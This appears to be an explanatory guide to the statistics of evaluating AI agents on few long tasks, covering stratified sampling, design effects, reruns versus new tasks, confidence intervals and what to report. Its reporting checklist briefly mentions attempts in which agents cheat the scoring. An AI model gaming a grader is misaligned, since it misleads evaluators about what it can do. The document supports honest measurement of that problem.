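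The same reasoning can justify testing an AI agent on only a few long tasks. Suppose a company must add safeguards if an agent's success rate on some dangerous kind of project is above 20%. An agent with a success rate of exactly 20% would succeed at three randomly drawn projects in a row less than 1% of the time, so if the agent succeeds at all three, the company can stop testing and add the safeguards. Three failures would be less informative, since an agent with a 50% success rate would fail all three one time in eight.

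### List the kinds of task

The next step is to list what the domain contains. Medical examiners do this with a specification table, which lists the areas a test must cover and the cases chosen for each. *Script Concordance Tests* describes an emergency medicine test for which three experts selected situations by how common and severe they were and by the patients' sex and age. A table for software repair might list routine changes, rare failures, security faults and old code, with each one's share of the domain.

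An evaluator can then draw tasks separately from each row, a method called stratified sampling, to estimate the overall success rate more precisely. For example, OpenAI's success rates were 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code to run finished models. If these three kinds of task were equally common and made up the whole domain, 12 tasks drawn at random would estimate the overall success rate with a standard error of 14.4 percentage points. Drawing four tasks of each kind would reduce the standard error to 12.7 points, about the same as drawing 15 tasks at random.

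That is a modest gain, but stratifying also ensures that no kind of task is missing. Six random tasks would leave out at least one of the three kinds about a quarter of the time, and three random tasks would leave one out 78% of the time. So stratification matters most for the small samples that long tasks require. It provides some of the breadth that people want without making any task shorter. Estimating how much results vary within each kind requires at least two tasks of that kind.

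Tasks can also resemble one another because they come from the same source. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small mathematics model on school problems built from templates, each of which produces many variants with different details. The standard deviation of the score across draws was 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten variants of each of ten templates.

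Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the variance of an average:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of problems from each source and ρ is the correlation between results on two problems from the same source. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for the templates, which gives a design effect of about 7.7. By this formula, 100 problems from ten templates provide about as much information as 13 unrelated ones.

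Real programming tasks were much less alike. For SWE-bench Verified, whose issues come from 12 code repositories, ρ was typically about 0.03. Forty tasks from two repositories were still only as informative as about 26 random ones, but five tasks from each of eight repositories were as informative as a random sample of 40. An evaluator can therefore save some set-up work by taking several tasks from each project, if there are enough projects.

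### Run a pilot

To choose how many tasks to use and how many times to run each, the evaluator needs a rough idea of how much results vary between tasks and between runs of the same task. One run per task can't separate the two. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, recommend a pilot with two or three runs of each task. They tested 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems, using two versions of the instructions. On average, models passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so there was little random variation for further runs to average out.

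Even unlimited reruns would have narrowed the interval by only 14% for the typical model and 23% for the model whose results varied most. These figures apply to short problems and one fairly low randomness setting. An agent that makes hundreds of decisions in a long project may be less consistent, which is a reason to run the pilot on tasks of the intended length.

Published results from other systems can sometimes serve as a pilot. Qiu used the results of ten randomly chosen systems on SWE-bench Verified to predict how much the scores of 119 others would vary if the tasks came from fewer repositories. With at least two repositories, the predictions were within 3% of the typical result. They were less accurate for individual systems, so an evaluator should recalculate the prediction once the new system's own results are available.

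*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) divided a fixed number of model calls between questions, rewordings of questions and repeats, using MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in the estimated score. After a pilot of 30 questions, the best plan was to use the remaining 170 questions before trying new wordings. This roughly halved the error compared with asking each question three times in the same words.

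### Reruns or new tasks?

METR's results for GPT-5 on tasks near its time horizon illustrate the choice for agents. If the model always passes a third of the tasks, always fails a third and passes the rest half the time, the variance between tasks is 1/6 and the variance within tasks, caused by luck, is 1/12. With N tasks and R runs of each, the standard error of the success rate is

√[(between-task variance + within-task variance/R) / N]

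| Design | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks, one run each | 10 | 16 points |
| 10 tasks, eight runs each | 80 | 13 points |
| 80 tasks, one run each | 80 | 5.6 points |

Running the same ten tasks eight times as often reduces the error by only three points. If new tasks cost nothing, adding them would always be better than rerunning old ones.

But long tasks are expensive to create. At the rate estimated in *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, having two people do a 32-hour task costs about $20,000, before counting the work of designing it. If an agent's run costs $200, a new task costs as much as 100 runs. Zhou and colleagues give the number of runs per task that minimises the error for a fixed budget:

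best number of runs = √[(cost of a new task / cost of a run) × (within-task variance / between-task variance)]

An evaluator who runs an expensive task too few times learns little about how reliably the agent does it, but extra runs waste money once the result is clear. The formula balances these two kinds of waste. For GPT-5 the ratio of variances is one half, so if a task costs as much as 100 runs, the best number of runs per task is √50, or about seven.

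The number of runs per task doesn't need to be exact. For the same total cost, the standard error would be only about 2% larger with three or fifteen runs per task than with seven, but 15% larger with one. A rough pilot is therefore good enough for choosing the number. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the typical ratio of within-task to between-task variance was 0.34, and estimates from small pilots were off by about 0.2 on average. At the same costs, an evaluator who took the ratio to be 0.14 or 0.54 would choose four or seven runs instead of six, and the standard error would be less than 1% above the minimum.

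Reusing a task also lowers its cost per model. If creating a task costs as much as 100 runs and 50 models attempt it, that cost falls to the equivalent of two runs per model, and the best number of runs per task falls to one for each model. An organisation that tests every new model should therefore spend a larger share of its budget on new tasks than a company that tests one agent once. The saving lasts only as long as the tasks stay out of the models' training data.

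### Reruns for a fixed set of tasks

If the claim is about the tasks themselves, reruns are the right way to reduce the error. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) considers 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each. If a task's five runs always agreed, running each task once would give the exact score with a fifth of the runs. But an evaluator who ran each task only once could not know whether repeated runs would agree, so some of the budget has to go on repeats.

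*Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) proposes a pilot on every task, followed by more runs of the tasks whose results vary. A set of 30 tasks that followed the GPT-5 pattern exactly would have ten that are always passed, ten that are always failed and ten that are passed half the time. Running each task six times would give a standard error of 2.2 points for the average on those 30 tasks. An evaluator who already knew which tasks varied could run those ten 16 times each and the other 20 once, which would reduce the error to 1.3 points for the same 180 runs. A real pilot would do less well because it would probably miss some of the tasks that vary. Two runs of a task with an even chance of passing give the same result half the time.

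This hardly improves the estimate of the agent's success rate on all such tasks. The standard error would fall only from 7.8 points to 7.6, because nearly all of it comes from sampling only 30 tasks.

### Comparing two agents

Reruns are more useful for comparing two agents on the same tasks than for estimating one agent's success rate, because shared difficulty cancels out in the comparison. Suppose two agents both have the GPT-5 variances and their chances of success on each task correlate at 0.75. With ten tasks run once each, the standard error of the difference between their success rates is 16 points. Running each task eight times reduces it to 10 points, compared with 13 in the single-agent case. Running eighty tasks once each would still be better, at 5.6 points.

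An evaluator can save money by stopping part of the way through a large benchmark, but how much depends on the benchmark. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed public results to find when a partial run would have led to the same conclusion as the full one. Partial runs had to produce few wrong conclusions, include tasks from every group in the benchmark, and give a definite answer for at least three-quarters of the comparisons. Deciding which system had the higher score took 15% of the tasks on AppWorld, where agents operate everyday apps, 25% on the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, and 90% on SWE-bench Verified.

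Fewer tasks may be enough if a buyer cares only whether one agent leads by a certain margin. On SWE-bench Lite, another set of software issues, even 95% of the tasks were not enough to meet Huang's requirements for deciding which system scored higher, but a smaller sample was enough to decide whether one led by more than five or ten points. These results concern agreement with the full benchmark, so they don't show how many tasks are needed to compare agents on software work in general.

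### Scoring the stages of a long task

Advocates of depth can reasonably object to scoring a four-hour project as a single pass or fail. An evaluator could instead score eight stages, such as finding the fault, planning a repair and testing it, to give credit for partial success and show where the agent went wrong. But Davey and colleagues point out that scores from the same task break the usual statistical assumption of independence. For example, an agent that misunderstands the project in the first stage may lose marks in all the others.

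The design effect can be used to estimate roughly how much information the extra scores add. If stages of the same project correlate at 0.5, ten projects with eight stages each provide about as much information as 18 independent stages. Splitting the projects into more stages can't raise this above 20, the number of projects divided by the correlation. PaperBench has 8,316 scored requirements from only 20 papers, so at the same correlation they would provide roughly as much information as 40 independent requirements at most.

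Restarting each stage from a correct intermediate version stops one early mistake from affecting all the later scores. However, the agent then doesn't have to recover from its own mistakes, and testing that is one of the main reasons for setting a long task. It makes sense to score some projects both ways, by having the agent attempt the whole project and then starting a fresh copy of the agent at the later stages. If the copy does those stages well but the original attempt failed, the cause was probably a mistake in an earlier stage or a failure to recover from it.

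Asking several separate questions about one case is a better way to add breadth when preparing the case takes most of the time. *Script Concordance Tests* reports that tests with 20 cases and 60 questions take an hour and reach reliabilities above 0.75. The questions have to be independent, so it advises against following one case from diagnosis through investigation to treatment. It also recommends against asking two successive questions about the same diagnosis or treatment, because examinees may think the new information in one carries over to the other.

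A similar AI test might set up one large program and ask for three unrelated repairs, restoring the original code before each. The formula for the best number of questions per medical case applies here too, with the cost of setting up the program replacing the time to read a case. This design suits someone who wants a broad sample of realistic repairs, but it is less useful for seeing how an agent manages a project over many hours, because each repair is still short.

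### Combining short and long tasks

A test that combines short tasks with a single long project can predict real work better than a test of the same length using only one kind of task. In the eight-hour example, eighty six-minute tasks had a correlation of 0.66 with performance in the target domain, assuming a true correlation of 0.70, and two four-hour projects had a correlation of 0.55. If the evaluator instead uses forty short tasks and one project, the best weighted average of the two scores has a correlation of 0.68, with the short tasks counting about twice as much as the project. This assumes that the two kinds of task are related only through their connection with the target.

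That is only slightly better than the short tasks alone, and the evaluator would need to know the correlations to choose the weights. Eight one-hour tasks would still do better, at 0.78. An evaluator should therefore check whether tasks of intermediate length would work instead before combining very short tasks with very long ones.

The better argument for a mixed test is that the long tasks can expose a false claim. For example, an agent might pass 90% of the short tasks, leading its developer to claim that it can also complete at least 80% of four-hour projects. If that were true, the agent would have less than a 1% chance of failing three randomly drawn projects in a row, so three failures would be strong evidence against the claim. Reading the attempts could show whether the cause was poor planning, an unfamiliar tool or a broken task.

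This division of work draws on all four views. The short tasks provide the breadth a dependable average needs, and the projects test the extrapolation that Kane would regard as the weak part of the argument. Close reading serves those who favour depth. The evaluator can keep Messick's distinction by reporting the project results separately from the general score. However, each part is weaker than it would be with the whole budget.

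### Different tasks for different agents

Schools can measure a group well by giving its members different tasks, and the same design works for some claims about AI. Suppose an evaluator wants the average success rate of five agents and has a budget of ten runs for each. If all five attempt the same ten tasks, and their results are related as in the two-agent example, the standard error of the average is about 12 points. If each agent attempts a different set of ten tasks, the standard error falls to about 7 points because the average covers 50 tasks.

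Giving each agent different tasks is a bad design for ranking them, because their scores may differ only because one received an easier set. In the two-agent example, the standard error of the difference would rise from 16 points to 22. The design would also cost more if every new task needed its own human times. It is worth using only when the claim is about the agents as a group, or when the tasks already exist.

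### What pooling benchmarks saves

Spreading tasks over several benchmarks makes a general ranking of models more reliable, and it can also cost less. Hardy and colleagues put the cost of running nine benchmarks in full at more than $47,000. They project that running an equal number of tasks from each would rank the models about as reliably for around $19,000.

The largest projected saving, 83%, comes from using about 14 tasks from each benchmark, at a total cost of $8,144, but the ranking is somewhat less reliable, with a coefficient of about 0.71 instead of 0.75. For choosing which models to study further, the saving may be worth the lost reliability. The projection counts the cost of running existing benchmarks and assumes no set-up cost for adding another. An evaluator who had to create nine new kinds of long task would save much less.

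### When the agent has to be nearly perfect

Small samples are least useful for testing claims about very high success rates. A researcher at METR estimated in January 2026 that measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. An agent with a 99% success rate would fail about three of them. If an agent passed all 300, the evaluator could rule out a success rate below 99% with 95% confidence. If it passed ten out of ten, the evaluator could rule out only rates below 74% with the same confidence.

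Running 50 tasks six times each also makes 300 runs, but it would not be a substitute. An agent might pass all 50 every time and still fail on a kind of task the evaluator left out. The researcher requires diverse tasks because the aim is to find the unusual job that the agent would fail in real use.

The tasks also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them are impossible because of a broken grader or missing file, even a perfect agent will score only 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon will be zero. At the rate given earlier, measuring how long humans take on 300 tasks of 32 hours each would cost about $6 million, and someone would also have to check each task for faults. A company that needs 99% reliability on long projects may have to rely on other evidence, such as records of real use or checks that catch the agent's mistakes before they do harm.

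### Intervals for small evaluations

The usual 95% interval for a success rate extends about two standard errors either side of the score. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results approximately follow a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested this method on simulated AI evaluations with between 3 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true success rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow.

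For a single agent and independent tasks, they recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The Wilson interval contains every success rate that is reasonably consistent with the result, and it calculates the expected error separately for each of those rates. The difference is large for ten tasks:

| Tasks passed out of ten | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 42% to 98% | 40% to 89% |
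| 9 | 71% to 109% | 60% to 98% |
| 10 | 100% to 100% | 72% to 100% |

With nine passes the usual interval extends above 100%, and with ten it has no width. The Bayesian method starts by treating all success rates as equally likely and then updates on the results. For seven passes it gives an interval of 39% to 89%, almost the same as Wilson's.

Under either method, evaluators cannot count reruns as new tasks. With the GPT-5 variances, running ten tasks six times each gives about as much information about the domain as running 14 tasks once each, not 60. Zhou and colleagues found that intervals treating every run as independent were about half as wide as they should have been for claims about new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for claims about the fixed set of problems.

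Tasks from the same source need similar care. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian method that accounted for this grouping gave accurate intervals at all sample sizes. They also recommend a Bayesian method for comparing two models on the same questions, because it can take into account that the models tend to get the same questions wrong.

No calculation on a sample alone can measure variation that the sample doesn't contain. Qiu drew 40 software issues from a single repository and calculated intervals by resampling whole repositories. With only one repository to resample, the intervals never contained the true score. When Qiu used an estimate of the variation between repositories from earlier systems, the intervals contained the true score about 95% of the time. An evaluator with a few long tasks from one company could similarly use an estimate of the variation between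 companies, if someone has tested similar agents at several of them.

### What to report about ten long tasks

Suppose an agent passes seven of ten software projects that each take a skilled person about eight hours. "The agent completes 70% of day-long software projects" leaves out most of what a reader needs in order to judge the result. The evaluator should report:

- **The claim and the domain.** The evaluator should specify whether the result is about these ten projects, about a defined set of projects from which they came, or about programming ability more generally. A claim about programming ability needs evidence beyond the ten results.
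- **How the evaluator chose the tasks.** This includes how many candidates there were, which kinds of work are missing, and whether several tasks came from the same source. If the evaluator picked the ten by hand, the Wilson interval of 40% to 89% does not measure the uncertainty about the domain.
- **The conditions.** Readers need to know the model version, the scaffold, the limits on time and money, and the number of runs. The score belongs to the complete system unless the evaluator has tried other scaffolds.
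- **The result on each task.** Seven projects that the agent always passes and three that it always fails are a different finding from ten projects that it passes 70% of the time. The evaluator can tell these apart only by rerunning the tasks.
- **The scoring.** The evaluator should explain what counted as a pass, how often people doing the same tasks passed under the same scoring, and how many attempts involved cheating or a broken task.
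- **What close reading found.** If all three failures came from the agent forgetting an early instruction, a reader can look for the same fault elsewhere. The evaluator should present this as a possible pattern to test on other tasks.
- **The rule for any comparison.** Huang recommends stating how far ahead one agent has to be, which kinds of task a partial run must cover, and how many comparisons may remain unresolved. If a rival passed six of the same ten projects, the honest conclusion is that the evaluation did not settle which agent is better.
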